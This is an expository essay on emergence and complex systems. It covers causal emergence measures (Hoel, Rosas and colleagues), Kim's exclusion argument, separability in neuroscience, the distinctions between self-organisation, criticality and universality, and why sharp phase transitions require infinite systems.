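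The dispute returned in 2012, in a special issue of the journal *Topics in Cognitive Science*. The issue's editors argued for treating cognition as a complex system, according to OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science. Wagenmakers, Han van der Maas and Farrell replied with a commentary called "Abstract Concepts Require Concrete Models". Its subtitle lists the field's favourite terms, from "nonlinearly coupled" to "multifractal", as things that cognitive scientists had not yet embraced. They demanded concrete models, which are easier to provide than mechanisms. The equation for two moving fingers does not mention nerves or muscles, but it is specific enough to be tested and found wrong.

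Aguilera and colleagues provide the kind of concrete model that supporters of interaction need. They simulated a wheeled robot that chooses between two kinds of light. Three coupled Kuramoto-type oscillators control it, and the strength of each connection changes whenever an oscillator strays too far from its preferred timing relative to the others. The robot's activity was multifractal and showed 1/f noise, but only when the connections could change and the robot was strongly coupled to its surroundings. The model therefore shows that interaction across brain, body and environment can produce 1/f noise, and which interactions matter in one case. But it was not designed to fit any human task, and it doesn't predict how long people take to name a word. Calling it critical is also hard to justify, because three oscillators are too few for a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

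*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* is closer to ordinary experiments. It covers estimates, choices, confidence and reaction times in a single model. In this model, people judge by drawing samples from a range of possibilities, and successive samples resemble one another, so drift is a by-product of how people search for an answer. The model is as specific as Wagenmakers and colleagues wanted, but it explains drift by a procedure for calculating probabilities rather than by self-organisation near a critical point.

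A second regularity could help choose between models. When people name all the animals they can think of, most names come quickly, but a few come after very long gaps. *Understanding the structure of cognitive noise* reports that, for many people, the probability of a gap falls roughly as the inverse square of its length. The sum of the three independent processes in the table can resemble 1/f noise, but if their noise follows a bell curve, so does the sum, and very long gaps would be far too rare. Supporters of independent components would have to add something to produce the gaps, while supporters of criticality would have to build a model that names animals and check whether the same settings produce both the drift and the gaps.

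## Causal emergence and whether a whole explains more than its parts

Psychologists who study reaction times disagree about whether they can separate the contributions of a mind's components. Some philosophers have the more basic worry that if the components together cause everything a person does, the mind as a whole seems to have nothing left to cause.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into an argument now called the exclusion argument. Suppose a woman is thirsty and reaches for a glass. Her thirst could not have been different unless the state of her neurons had been different too. But that state of her neurons is enough to make her arm move. If her thirst also causes the movement, the movement has two sufficient causes, like a death from two bullets, either of which would have killed. This can happen by coincidence, but it is unlikely to happen every time somebody acts on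 a desire. Kim concluded that the thirst either is itself a physical state or has no physical effects.

Kim denied that his argument leaves only particles as causes, although it seems to threaten every higher level, including neurons and bees. A ten-kilogram table can do things that none of its atoms can do, but its mass is just their combined mass, so the table's mass does not compete with the atoms as a cause. The same is true of most order parameters, including magnetisation and the relative phase of two fingers. Kim's argument is a problem only for someone who thinks a whole does something that its parts, arranged as they are, do not.

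### Weak and strong answers

Mark Bedau counts a behaviour as weakly emergent only if there is no quicker way to derive it than step-by-step simulation. This is hard to establish, because someone may later find a shortcut. The logistic map is chaotic at both r = 3.7 and r = 4. At r = 4 a formula gives any later value directly:

x(t) = sin²(2ᵗ·θ), where sin²θ is the starting value

Nobody knows such a formula for r = 3.7. Bedau's definition also does not address Kim's problem, because it concerns how we can derive a behaviour, not what causes it.

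Jessica Wilson's *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024) defends two forms of emergence that do answer Kim. In the weak form, a higher-level feature has some, but not all, of the causal powers of the lower-level state it depends on. A quorum of honeybee scouts at a nest site is an example. The particular scouts at the site cause others to start piping, but they also have effects that depend on their identity, such as which bees are tired afterwards. The quorum has only the power to start the piping, which any other group of that size would also have had. Since the scouts and the quorum share this power, they are not rival causes of the piping.

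A critic could reply that the scouts would have caused the piping anyway, so "quorum" is merely a useful word for them. Wilson would answer that a feature with fewer powers is a different feature, even if it adds no new power. Explanations of swarms and moving fingers need only this modest sort of independence.

In strong emergence, the higher-level feature has a fundamentally new power that the lower-level state lacks. Physical causes are then not always sufficient, and Kim's argument fails at its first step. Wilson finds most existing arguments for strong emergence unconvincing, but argues that free will is strongly emergent.

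David Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence. Someone who knew every physical fact about a brain could in principle work out how it distinguishes colours and controls speech, but it seems they still could not deduce that seeing red feels like anything. Chalmers adds that we can coherently imagine a physical duplicate of a person with no experience at all. He infers that consciousness depends on the brain through additional laws of nature. Physicalists reply that these arguments may reveal a gap in our concepts rather than in the world. Even if Chalmers is right, consciousness need not have new causal powers. Kim's argument suggests that it has none if physical causes are sufficient for all behaviour.

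### Measuring how informative causes are

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel treats the dispute as something one can settle by measurement. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, represents a system by its possible states and the probability of moving from each state to every other. An experimenter sets the system to each state equally often and observes which state comes next. Effective information is the amount by which knowing the chosen state reduces uncertainty about the next one:

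EI = H(next state) − average H(next state, given the chosen state)

H is uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Causal emergence occurs if a coarse-grained description of the system has more effective information than the detailed one.

One of Hoel's examples has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system moves at random to one of these three, with equal probability. From state 4, it never leaves. If the experimenter sets the system to each state a quarter of the time, all four are equally likely to come next, so the uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits. Knowing which state the experimenter chose removes all of this uncertainty if it was state 4. Otherwise three possibilities remain, or 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is ¾ × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

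We can group states 1 to 3 as A and put state 4 in its own group, B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If the experimenter chooses each group half of the time, the effective information is 1 bit. The grouped description is therefore more informative than the detailed one, even though it doesn't distinguish between states 1, 2 and 3.

Hoel explains the gain by splitting effective information into two factors. The first is the most information the description could carry, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two. The second, effectiveness, is the fraction of that maximum it actually carries. Grouping the states halves the first factor but raises the second from 0.41 to 1. Hoel compares this to an error-correcting code, which sends fewer distinct signals over a noisy line but makes each reliable.

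### The choice of interventions

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2017 that the gain is just "a normalization issue". When the experimenter chooses each group half the time, states 1, 2 and 3 each come up a sixth of the time and state 4 comes up half the time. The detailed description should be measured with these same weights. The table shows how much information each description carries under both sets of weights.

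| Weights on states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Four states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Within each row the two descriptions are equally informative. Hoel's gain comes from comparing four states in the first row with two groups in the second. Aaronson makes the point in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* with a system of eight states, in which the first seven all lead to the first and the eighth leads to itself. The system has no randomness, but grouping the first seven states still raises the effective information from 0.54 bits to 1. In any system, the detailed state determines the group, so the groups can never be more informative if the weights match.

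Hoel replies in *a primer on causal emergence* that matching weights make no sense in practice. To measure how a light switch affects a bulb, an experimenter would have to count the arrangements of atoms that correspond to "up" and "down" and weight the two positions by those counts. Experimenters instead put the switch up half of the time and down half of the time, just as doctors in a trial may give half of the patients a drug and the other half a placebo. Hoel adds that someone who gives the four states weights of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2 is already treating the first three as a group.

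This is a good defence of how scientists choose experiments, but it doesn't show that the groups have causal power that the four states lack. One bit is also the most information that any choice of weights can get out of the four-state system, so the grouping reaches a limit set by the detailed probabilities. The grouping contributes knowledge of where to intervene. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, similarly argues that Hoel's approach supports only epistemic emergence, which concerns what we can learn about a system.

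Setting a system to a group of states can also be ambiguous. In the example, it doesn't matter which member of group A the experimenter picks, because all three behave alike. But suppose that state 1 led to state 4 half of the time. Setting the system to A would then lead to B half of the time if the experimenter always used state 1, and never if the experimenter used state 2 or 3. Hoel averages over the members, which gives a probability of one sixth, but this number describes an experimental procedure as much as it describes the system. Eberhardt and Lee (2022) raise this problem in *Causal Emergence*, and also show that the result can depend on whether one leaves out a variable before or after grouping states.

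### Hoel's revision

Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, examined whether causal emergence appears only with effective information. They compared over a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields, and found that almost all combine sufficiency and necessity. A cause's sufficiency is the probability of the effect when the cause occurs. Its necessity is one minus the probability of the effect when something else occurs instead. In a model with 16 states in two groups, every measure was higher for the groups than for the individual states in at least some cases, under several ways of choosing the interventions. The exception was effective information with the weights that the system produces when left alone, which match as Aaronson demands. It showed no gain on average.

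The best case for Hoel's idea rests on sufficiency and necessity. In the four-state system, being in state 1 is sufficient for the system to be in group A at the next step, but it is not necessary, because states 2 and 3 have the same effect. Being in group A is both sufficient and necessary. So "because it was in A" explains why the system is in A better than "because it was in state 1", which includes an irrelevant detail. Hoel says the same of a thermostat that reads 20 °C. The room's temperature explains the reading, and the exact positions and speeds of the air molecules do not matter. Kim could accept this, since being in group A is the physical fact of being in one of three states.

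*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) builds a new theory on these quantities. It drops the number of states as a separate factor and compares levels by their effectiveness, or by a similar score for sufficiency and necessity. The gain now remains even when the weights match. With weights of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, the four-state description carries 1 bit out of a possible 2, so its effectiveness is 0.5, while that of the groups is 1. The detailed description predicts the group perfectly, but it scores lower because it is also tested on which of states 1, 2 and 3 will come next, which is impossible to predict. The revised score measures how reliable a description is. A less detailed description can certainly be more reliable, and reductionists don't need to deny this.

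The new theory also divides the gain among levels by grouping the states a few at a time and recording how much each step adds. With equal weights at every level, the effectiveness in the example is 0.41 for four states, 0.58 after grouping states 1 and 2, and 1 after adding state 3 to the group, so the steps contribute 0.17 and 0.42. Hoel calls a system more complex if many steps contribute about equally. The published version, *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026), gives 1.67 bits of this complexity for a system whose causal structure is mostly at its top and bottom levels, and 2.56 bits for one with intermediate levels.

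However, an intermediate level can be an artefact of the route. The pair of states 1 and 2 is equivalent to the pair 1 and 3, but the calculation credits whichever pair comes first on the route. Hoel acknowledges that using a single route is a limitation, and *Engineering Emergence* (2025) uses a whole lattice of groupings instead.

Neither version refutes Kim. In both, causal emergence disappears if every detailed state leads to exactly one state and no two lead to the same one, which is how classical physics describes an isolated system. Hoel replies that nobody knows whether fundamental physics has this property, and that scientists nearly always study systems open to outside noise. The theory is therefore relevant to choosing a level at which to study neurons. But Kim's argument was about whether all the physical causes together leave anything to explain, and the outside noise has physical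 causes too.

Brains also have far too many states for anyone to search every possible grouping. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, eight in 4,140, and sixteen in more than ten billion. Just four neurons that are each on or off have sixteen states between them. Researchers who apply Hoel's measure to larger systems therefore have to use shortcuts or choose a grouping in advance.

### Information found only in the whole

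Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, avoid this search. They start from recordings of a system's parts and some feature V of the whole, such as the centre of a flock of birds, and ask whether V predicts the future in a way that no part does alone.

Suppose two neurons each fire or stay silent at every step. If exactly one fires now, exactly one, chosen at random, will fire next. Otherwise, either both or neither will fire next, also at random. Let V be whether the number of firing neurons is odd or even. If all four starting states are equally likely, one neuron's activity alone doesn't help predict the next V, but the current V predicts it perfectly. Information available only from several parts together is called synergistic.

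A practical test for it subtracts what the parts predict individually:

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(one part now; V next)

Here I is the information, in bits, that one quantity gives about another. For the two neurons, Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. Hoel's original measure shows no gain, because the effective information is 1 bit whether we describe the system by its four states or by V. The system is therefore emergent according to Ψ but not according to Hoel's measure.

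They disagree because Hoel compares the whole with the complete state of all the parts, whereas Rosas and colleagues compare it with the parts taken one at a time. Someone who knows what both neurons are doing knows V as well. Jessica Wilson argues that the lower level should include combinations and configurations of parts, because a reductionist may appeal to those too. By that standard, V belongs to the lower level, and a positive Ψ is not evidence against reductionism.

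Rosas and colleagues also define downward causation, which occurs when V predicts the future of a single part and the parts individually do not. Suppose that a neuron fires next if exactly one of two neurons fires now. If all four combinations of their activity are equally likely, neither neuron alone helps to predict this, but V does. This meets their definition of downward causation, although an ordinary circuit could produce it with nothing acting on the neuron except other cells. They use the term causal decoupling for cases like the earlier pair of neurons, where V predicts only the next V and not what either neuron will do.

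### A monkey's reach

Besides simulated flocks and cellular automata, Rosas and colleagues analysed recordings from macaques reaching for food. Sixty-four electrodes on the surface of the left hemisphere recorded activity while cameras tracked the right wrist. They trained a program to estimate the wrist's position from the electrode recordings and used this estimate as V. Ψ was positive, so the estimate contained more information about its own future than the sum of the information from each electrode. The researchers concluded that information about the movement is an emergent feature of the recorded activity.

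A zero or negative Ψ would not have ruled out emergence. If all 64 electrodes carry the same 0.1 bits about the next V, the formula subtracts those 0.1 bits 64 times, for a total of 6.4 bits, which can hide a good deal of synergy. The review *Emergence* (2025) therefore treats the method as giving a sufficient but not necessary condition for emergence. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026) aims to correct the double counting.

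A positive Ψ can also come from the recording equipment. Suppose one electrode picks up a slowly changing signal and strong noise, while another picks up only the same noise, perhaps because both share a reference electrode. Subtracting one recording from the other recovers the signal. If the signal's successive values have a correlation of 0.9, the noise is new at each step and has nine times the signal's variance, and both follow bell curves, then Ψ for the difference is about 1.1 bits, even though the signal comes from one place and no parts of the brain are interacting. Researchers could check for this by removing the shared noise and recalculating Ψ.

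Even without such noise, the result would not show that the brain acts as a whole. A positive Ψ may depend on only two of the 64 electrodes. Each electrode's signal is also treated as a single part, although it combines the signals of many neurons.

Rosas and colleagues say that, for recordings like these, "causal" only means predictive. Hoel objects that predictive information depends on how much a system happens to vary. In the pair of neurons, for example, V never changes, whether it starts odd or even, so in a single long recording it would carry no information and Ψ would be 0. Across many recordings with random starts, Ψ would be 1, although the connections are the same. More recordings of spontaneous activity cannot address this objection, but stimulating some of the neurons and observing the others would.

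### What the measures could show about consciousness

Hoel's measures depend only on how likely each state is to follow another, and Ψ depends only on the statistics of a recording. If Chalmers's duplicate without experience were possible, its brain would go through the same states with the same probabilities as the conscious person's, so each measure would have the same value for both. The measures therefore cannot show whether consciousness is strongly emergent.

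Integrated information theory, which Hoel's former supervisor Giulio Tononi proposed, does connect a related measure to consciousness. It starts from postulates about what experience is like and identifies consciousness with a certain kind of integrated causal structure. A high value of the measure indicates consciousness only if one accepts the postulates.

The measures could still be useful as markers. Researchers could calculate Ψ for the same people awake, in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia, and check whether it predicts their reports of experience better than simpler measures do. They would have to be careful about redundancy, because if an anaesthetic makes the signals at different electrodes more alike, Ψ may fall just because the formula subtracts the shared information more often. Comolatti and Hoel also suggest that causal emergence could help identify the scale of the brain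 activity that accompanies consciousness, such as single neurons or larger groups. Testing this would require interventions at both scales.

If consciousness has new causal powers, as some versions of strong emergence imply, some neurons in a conscious brain should behave in ways that their channels, inputs and chemical surroundings do not explain. Looking for such neurons would be a more direct test. But recognising one would require knowing how neurons normally behave in a brain, and much of what scientists know about neurons comes from cells in a dish.

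### Do neurons behave the same way outside the brain?

Wedgwood, McGivern and Harris (2026), in *Identifying and investigating emergent behaviour in neural systems*, separate three assumptions behind the usual reductionist approach to brains. Derivability is the assumption that we can derive what the brain does from the features of its components. Separability is the assumption that we can learn the relevant features by studying the components in relative isolation. Practical optimism is the expectation that better computers and instruments will overcome the remaining difficulties.

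Debates about emergence have mostly concerned derivability and practical optimism. Strong emergentists deny derivability. Wedgwood and colleagues cite some accounts of consciousness as the clearest current example of strong emergence in neuroscience, and they associate weak emergence mainly with pessimism about practical difficulties. They think the most promising approach to much of the brain's behaviour is to give up separability but keep derivability.

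Their evidence comes mostly from cell cultures. Separability sometimes seems to hold. In flat cultures of rat cortical neurons, synapse density rose in proportion to neuron density. But when other researchers grew rat hippocampal neurons with astrocytes, a type of supporting cell, the results depended on the shape of the culture. In three-dimensional cultures, the axons formed bundles and the astrocytes divided the space into separate territories. Neither happened in flat cultures, where the cells interacted mainly with the plate and the surrounding liquid instead of with one another. Similarly, tissue models of Alzheimer's disease form amyloid plaques only in three dimensions.

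These cases show that flat cultures can mislead, but a brain's behaviour may still be derivable from its cells, because a three-dimensional culture also consists of cells that researchers can measure and control. Wedgwood and colleagues describe giving up separability as a stronger form of emergence than practical pessimism, but this is still weak emergence as long as the behaviour follows from the cells as they are in the tissue.

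A new behaviour of the whole doesn't always count against separability either. Wedgwood and colleagues describe pairs of neurons that fire in alternation when synapses connect them, although neither fires rhythmically alone. If one can predict the alternation from how each isolated neuron responds to input like that from its partner, separability holds even though the rhythm is new. Separability fails if being connected changes the neurons themselves, for instance by altering which channels they make.

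The worm *C. elegans* is a similar case. Biologists have mapped the connections of its 302 neurons but still struggle to derive its behaviour from them. This could be because the neurons behave differently in isolation, or because a wiring diagram leaves out connection strengths and the effects of chemicals that spread between cells. The second explanation is a practical difficulty, not a failure of separability.

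Wedgwood and colleagues do not require downward causation for emergence, and they use electric fields to illustrate why. Active neurons together produce an electric field, which can affect how each of them fires. One can describe this as the whole acting on its parts, or as neurons acting on one another through the field. Both descriptions lead to the same predictions, so no recording could distinguish between them.

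They also warn that information-based measures may describe emergence in a model but not in the brain. If a model's neurons have the properties of cells in a flat culture, its effective information may be correct for the model but wrong for living tissue. Researchers therefore need to model the components accurately before measuring the whole.

Experimenters can at least test separability. They could measure how a type of neuron responds to inputs in a dish, and use this to predict how neurons of the same type respond to similar inputs in living tissue. If the prediction failed, they could repeat the measurements in the tissue and try to predict new responses there. If the new predictions succeeded, the neurons would not be separable, but their behaviour would still be derivable. If the new predictions also failed, the experimenters would most likely have missed an input. Strong emergence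 would become a serious possibility only after they had ruled that out.

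## How the terms differ and which can occur without the others

These terms apply to different sorts of thing. A whole can have properties that its parts lack even if it did not organise itself, and a system can organise itself without being near a critical point. Writers on complex systems use the terms together so often that evidence for one can look like evidence for the rest.

Nonlinearity is a property of equations. Self-organisation is a process, while symmetry breaking and phase transitions are kinds of change. Emergence is a relation between two levels of one system, and universality is a relation between different systems.

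Fromm's *Ten Questions about Emergence* associates emergence and self-organisation with different boundaries. Self-organisation depends on whether the order came from inside the boundary between a system and its surroundings, while emergence concerns the boundary between the parts and the whole. A system can therefore have one without the other.

### Which terms can come apart

The logistic map is nonlinear, but it has only one variable, so it has no parts that could become ordered. *Measuring complexity* (Wiesner and Ladyman, 2019) gives a physical example, the chaotic pendulum, which need not have any of the features of a complex system.

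Self-organisation can also occur without nonlinearity. Suppose two people rate a film 2 and 8, and each repeatedly moves a quarter of the way towards the other's rating. The gap halves each time, and they converge on 5, which neither of them specified. The rule is linear, since doubling both starting ratings doubles every later one. But a linear rule could not make a swarm settle on one of two equally good sites. The swarm would need two separate attractors, and in a linear system any average of two resting states is also a resting state.

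When water boils, its density jumps, but liquid and vapour have the same symmetry, because on average both look the same in every direction and at every place. Menon and Callender, in *Turn and Face The Strange … Ch-Ch-Changes*, describe how to turn liquid water into vapour without a jump, by heating the liquid past 647 K (374 °C) at a pressure above 22 megapascals, lowering the pressure, and cooling it again. If liquid and vapour had different symmetries, the water would have to gain or lose a symmetry somewhere along this route, and there would be a transition at that point.

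Freezing is a better example of symmetry breaking than condensation, because liquid water has no preferred direction but ice does (Bizzarri, Naimark and colleagues, 2020, *Complexity in Biological Organization*). *Against Rigour* (Franklin, 2026) nevertheless describes condensation as breaking the symmetries of the gas.

The switch between two finger patterns also leaves a symmetry unchanged, because exchanging left and right makes no difference to either pattern. The symmetry breaks only during the switch, when chance determines which finger gets ahead.

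De Wolf and Holvoet (2005), in *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation*, argue that emergence and self-organisation can each occur without the other. For example, the volume of a gas in a steady state emerges from the interactions of its particles, but the gas does not become more ordered. *Why Emergence and Self-Organization are Conceptually Simple, Common and Natural* (2025) gives everyday examples of emergence without self-organisation. A car's top speed depends on how its parts fit together, and no single part has a top speed, but a designer arranged the parts. A yellow object behind blue glass looks green. The glass example doesn't need nonlinearity either, because doubling the light that falls on the object doubles the light that passes through the glass.

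De Wolf and Holvoet give an example of self-organisation without emergence, in which one agent directs a group of others according to a plan. They count the group as self-organising because nothing outside controls it, but not as emergent, because the plan already contains the result. By this definition, a swarm would be self-organising even if its queen chose the nest site. If self-organisation also excludes controllers inside the system, the group no longer qualifies. Self-organisation then always involves weak emergence, since the order follows from the interactions and no part contains it.

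Steady rolls in heated oil show self-organisation without criticality, because they have a typical width. A magnet that someone holds at its critical temperature shows criticality without self-organisation. According to Henschen's *Essay Review* (2021), Ladyman and Wiesner deny in *What Is a Complex System?* that a magnet's criticality is self-organised, because somebody has to tune it. Henschen also doubts that the order in a magnet arises spontaneously, since temperature is under outside control. This doubt seems mistaken, because the temperature does not determine whether the atoms end up pointing up or down.

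Universality can occur even when the parts do not interact. The total of a thousand dice and the number of heads in a thousand coin tosses both follow a bell curve very closely, although no die or toss affects another.

| This can occur | without this | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinearity | Self-organisation | The logistic map |
| Self-organisation | Nonlinearity | Two people who average their ratings |
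| Phase transition | Change of symmetry | Boiling water |
| Symmetry breaking | Phase transition | Turing's two cells, which are too few for a phase transition |
| Emergence | Self-organisation | A car's top speed |
| Self-organisation | Emergence | A group with a leader, but only if self-organisation allows leaders |
| Self-organisation | Criticality | Steady rolls in heated oil |
| Criticality | Self-organisation of the critical state | A magnet held at its critical temperature |
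| Universality | Interaction between parts | Totals of dice and of coin tosses |

### Conditions, products and constraints

Favela lists emergence, nonlinearity, self-organisation and universality side by side as features of cognition. Wiesner and Ladyman instead divide the features of complex systems into conditions and products. The conditions are large numbers of elements and interactions, disorder, feedback, and an exchange with the environment that keeps the system out of equilibrium. The products include nonlinearity, self-organisation, robustness, nested structure and memory. A system is complex if it meets all the conditions and has at least one of the products.

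Emergence is on neither list because it is the relation between the products and the conditions they emerge from. Henschen finds this clearer than defining emergence as irreducibility or unpredictability. Treating emergence as a relation also shows how someone using Favela's list could count the same thing twice. If neurons organise themselves into a pattern that no single neuron has, this could be counted once as self-organisation and again as emergence. Universality is also missing from Wiesner and Ladyman's table, although Henschen reports that their book includes universal behaviour among its general truths about complex systems.

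The conditions are not always easy to apply. A magnet at a constant temperature is in equilibrium, so it seems to fail the condition that a system be out of equilibrium. Yet Wiesner and Ladyman count many condensed-matter systems as complex, particularly those with phase transitions. It is also unclear whether two moving fingers meet the condition of having many elements, since there are only two fingers but the person moving them has billions of neurons.

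Wiesner and Ladyman warn that "nonlinearity" has several meanings. Some people use it for power laws, such as the one relating a mammal's energy use to its mass. Energy use grows roughly as mass to the power of 3/4, so a mammal 16 times as heavy needs only about 8 times the energy. Others use it for any correlation between parts, or for causal loops. The two film critics follow a linear equation, but their ratings become correlated, so their behaviour is linear in one sense and nonlinear in another. Henschen reports the book's conclusion that nonlinear equations are neither necessary nor sufficient for complexity.

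They also point out that measuring order cannot show where it came from. Ants form orderly lanes without a manager, while a supermarket's management arranges its checkout queues, yet both could score the same on a measure of order. The order in a system also differs from the order it produces. A beehive, for example, is ordered by the bees' division of labour, and it produces an ordered honeycomb. Likewise, regular finger movements do not show that the brain activity behind them is equally regular.

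Lawhead (2015), in *Self-Organization, Emergence, and Constraint in Complex Natural Systems*, describes emergence as a constraint on the whole. In an example from the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam, an odd number of three switches must be on, which allows four of the eight combinations. Each switch is on in two of those four, and each pair of switches takes each of its four possible settings once. Looking at only one or two switches therefore cannot reveal the constraint.

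Lawhead argues that the constraint is more than a limit on what we can know, and hopes that such examples can give strong emergence a physical meaning. But the example is only weakly emergent, because a simple circuit could impose the constraint by turning on the third switch whenever the first two match.

Lawhead also says that people often confuse order with organisation. Ashby, whom De Wolf and Holvoet quote, defines a system's organisation as how its next state depends on its present state and its inputs. Order can then be treated as a regularity in the states themselves. The constraint on the switches is a kind of order, because it limits which combinations can occur. It doesn't determine the organisation, since the switches could go through the four combinations in a fixed cycle or at random.

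Ashby called a system self-organising only if it changed its own organisation. The fingers do not meet this standard, because the same equation describes their movement before and after the switch, and the metronome changes the equation's constants. A brain that strengthens some of its own connections does meet it.

*Self-Organizing Systems* (2024) treats emergence and self-organisation as opposites. It measures emergence by how unpredictable a sequence is and organisation by how predictable it is, so a row of coin tosses has the most emergence possible and an endless row of ones has the most organisation. This measure of emergence describes novelty in a sequence rather than a relation between parts and a whole, so it does not conflict with the examples in the table.

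In the same review, self-organisation is a way of describing a system rather than a property of it. In an example from Stafford Beer, a thawing ice cream becomes physically more disordered but better organised for eating. Whether a system becomes more organised does depend on which variables we choose, but once we have chosen them, it is a question of fact whether interactions between the parts produced the order.

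### Three meanings of universality

In the strictest sense, systems are universal if they have the same critical exponents. Showing that they do requires measurements over a wide range of scales, with errors small enough to exclude other universality classes. The magnetisation exponents of iron and of single-axis magnets differ by only about 0.04, so an error of 0.05 would be too large to tell them apart.

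Relations between exponents are not enough. Butterfield and Bouatta (2011), in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, give one example:

α + 2β + γ = 2

The exponents α, β and γ describe how a magnet's heat capacity, magnetisation and response to a weak field change near its critical point, and they are related by α + 2β + γ = 2. Landau's simple theory gives values of 0, 0.5 and 1, while single-axis magnets have values of about 0.11, 0.33 and 1.24. Both sets satisfy the relation, the second within rounding, so satisfying it does not show which universality class a system belongs to. The exponent relation for neuronal avalanches has the same limitation.

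A second meaning of universality is that systems share a normal form. Evidence for this has to show which attractors appear, vanish or merge. One test is to measure how quickly each system recovers from a small disturbance as it nears the threshold. When two identical fingers move in anti-phase, the recovery rate is proportional to the distance from the threshold, so a quarter of the distance gives a quarter of the rate. For a class I neuron about to start firing, the rate is proportional to the square root of the distance, so a quarter of the distance gives half the rate.

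The third and weakest meaning is that the same equation fits different systems. To test such a claim, researchers should measure the equation's constants in one experiment, use them to predict the result of another, and check whether rival equations with the same symmetries do worse.

These meanings differ, because two systems can obey the same general equation but have different normal forms. The finger equation can also describe an arm and a leg. If the two limbs have different natural rates, the anti-phase valley vanishes by merging with a neighbouring hilltop, as a class I neuron's resting voltage merges with its threshold. The normal form is then different from that for two fingers, and the recovery rate should follow the square-root rule very close to the point where the valley vanishes. Systems with different equations can also share a normal form, as a laser and a swarm do.

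Bizzarri and colleagues go further and claim that a social network and an electrical circuit have identical emergent properties if they are wired in the same way. But in the model of eight people tapping, a strong enough second coupling term adds many stable patterns without changing the wiring, so wiring alone does not determine emergent properties. Bizzarri and colleagues also conclude from universality that emergence is a real feature of the world and not just of our knowledge. But renormalisation derives universality from interactions between the parts, so universality supports only weak emergence.

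### Why a sharp transition needs infinitely many parts

Physicists usually define a phase transition as a point where a system's free energy is not smooth, so that the free energy or one of its rates of change jumps or becomes infinite. This creates a problem, because the free energy is

F = −kT ln Z

where T is the temperature, k is a constant, and Z is a sum with one term, e^(−E/kT), for each possible state of energy E. Each term is positive and changes smoothly with temperature. A finite sum of such terms is smooth, and so is its logarithm. A system with finitely many atoms therefore cannot have a phase transition in this sense.

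Butterfield and Bouatta start with a single atom that can point up or down. In a magnetic field of strength h, measured relative to the jostling of heat, its average direction is tanh h, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Now suppose, as is nearly true in a cold magnet, that N atoms always point the same way. Their average direction is

m = tanh(Nh)

| Number of atoms | Field at which m reaches 0.9 |
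|---|---|
| 1 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 0.0147 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000147 |

The rise gets steeper as N grows, but it becomes a jump only if N is infinite. The same result follows from Z, which is e^(Nh) + e^(−Nh) in this example. The free energy can fail to be smooth only where Z is zero, which happens at imaginary values of h but never at real ones. The nearest zeros are π/(2N) away from h = 0, so they get closer to it as N grows but never reach it while N is finite.

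Butterfield and Bouatta mention that the physicist Hendrik Kramers held a vote at a 1937 meeting on whether infinite systems were needed. In 1944 Lars Onsager proved that an infinite two-dimensional magnet has a phase transition.

### What this implies for finite systems

Boiling water is a finite system, so philosophers disagree about what the infinite limit contributes to explaining it. Robert Batterman thinks the limit is essential. Franklin reports Batterman's argument that thermodynamics cannot be reduced to the physics of particles in the usual way if the link between them requires an infinite system. Menon and Callender discuss another of his arguments, about universality. In Wilson's method, systems in the same universality class all approach one description, their fixed point. A finite system never reaches it, because the averaging has to stop when one block covers the whole sample.

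Jeremy Butterfield argues that emergence and reduction are compatible. Butterfield and Bouatta say that one can deduce a new behaviour, a jump, by taking the limit of infinite system size. Finite systems show a weaker but still striking version, a steep rise, and only this version is physically real.

John Norton reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing approximations from idealisations. An approximation describes the real system inexactly, while an idealisation introduces a second, fictitious system. As a sphere grows, the ratio of its surface to its volume approaches zero, but no infinitely large sphere exists for which the ratio is zero. Physicists can likewise use the values that a magnet's properties approach as it grows without supposing that an infinite magnet exists. Fraser (2016) groups Norton with Butterfield and with Callender and Menon as critics of the view that the infinite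 limit is indispensable.

Craig Callender and Tarun Menon accept that "phase transition" may be a new concept at the level of thermodynamics. For a finite block of ice, melting differs only in degree from warming slightly, because all its properties change smoothly in both cases. But they deny that a new concept alone shows a failure of reduction. Particle physics has no concept of a can opener either, yet can openers consist of particles. Reduction would fail more seriously if particle physics could not explain why treating a finite system as infinite works so well.

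The table above gives such an explanation for the jump. With a million atoms, the rise is already so steep that it looks like a jump. Franklin adds, citing Sorin Bangu, that no measurement could distinguish a true jump from a steep enough slope.

Batterman's argument from universality is stronger, because it concerns what many systems have in common. But a finite system can come close enough to a fixed point. A magnet one centimetre wide has about 30 million atoms along each side, so the blocks can double in width about 25 times. In a single-axis magnet, this shrinks even the slowest-fading irrelevant details to less than a millionth of their original size. The fixed point describes what the systems have in common, and each system gets closer to it with every doubling.

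Franklin thinks much of this dispute has been about the wrong question. Philosophers have argued over whether a formal definition of reduction may include an infinite limit, instead of examining why the limit is a good approximation for each kind of system. Franklin's criticism seems right, and the answer is different for brains and for fingers.

### Brains and fingers

A brain has many neurons, but recordings allow few rounds of averaging. An eight-by-eight electrode array allows three rounds if each doubles the block width, and 1,024 neurons allow ten if each round combines them in pairs. Details that would fade after 25 rounds can therefore still affect the measured exponents.

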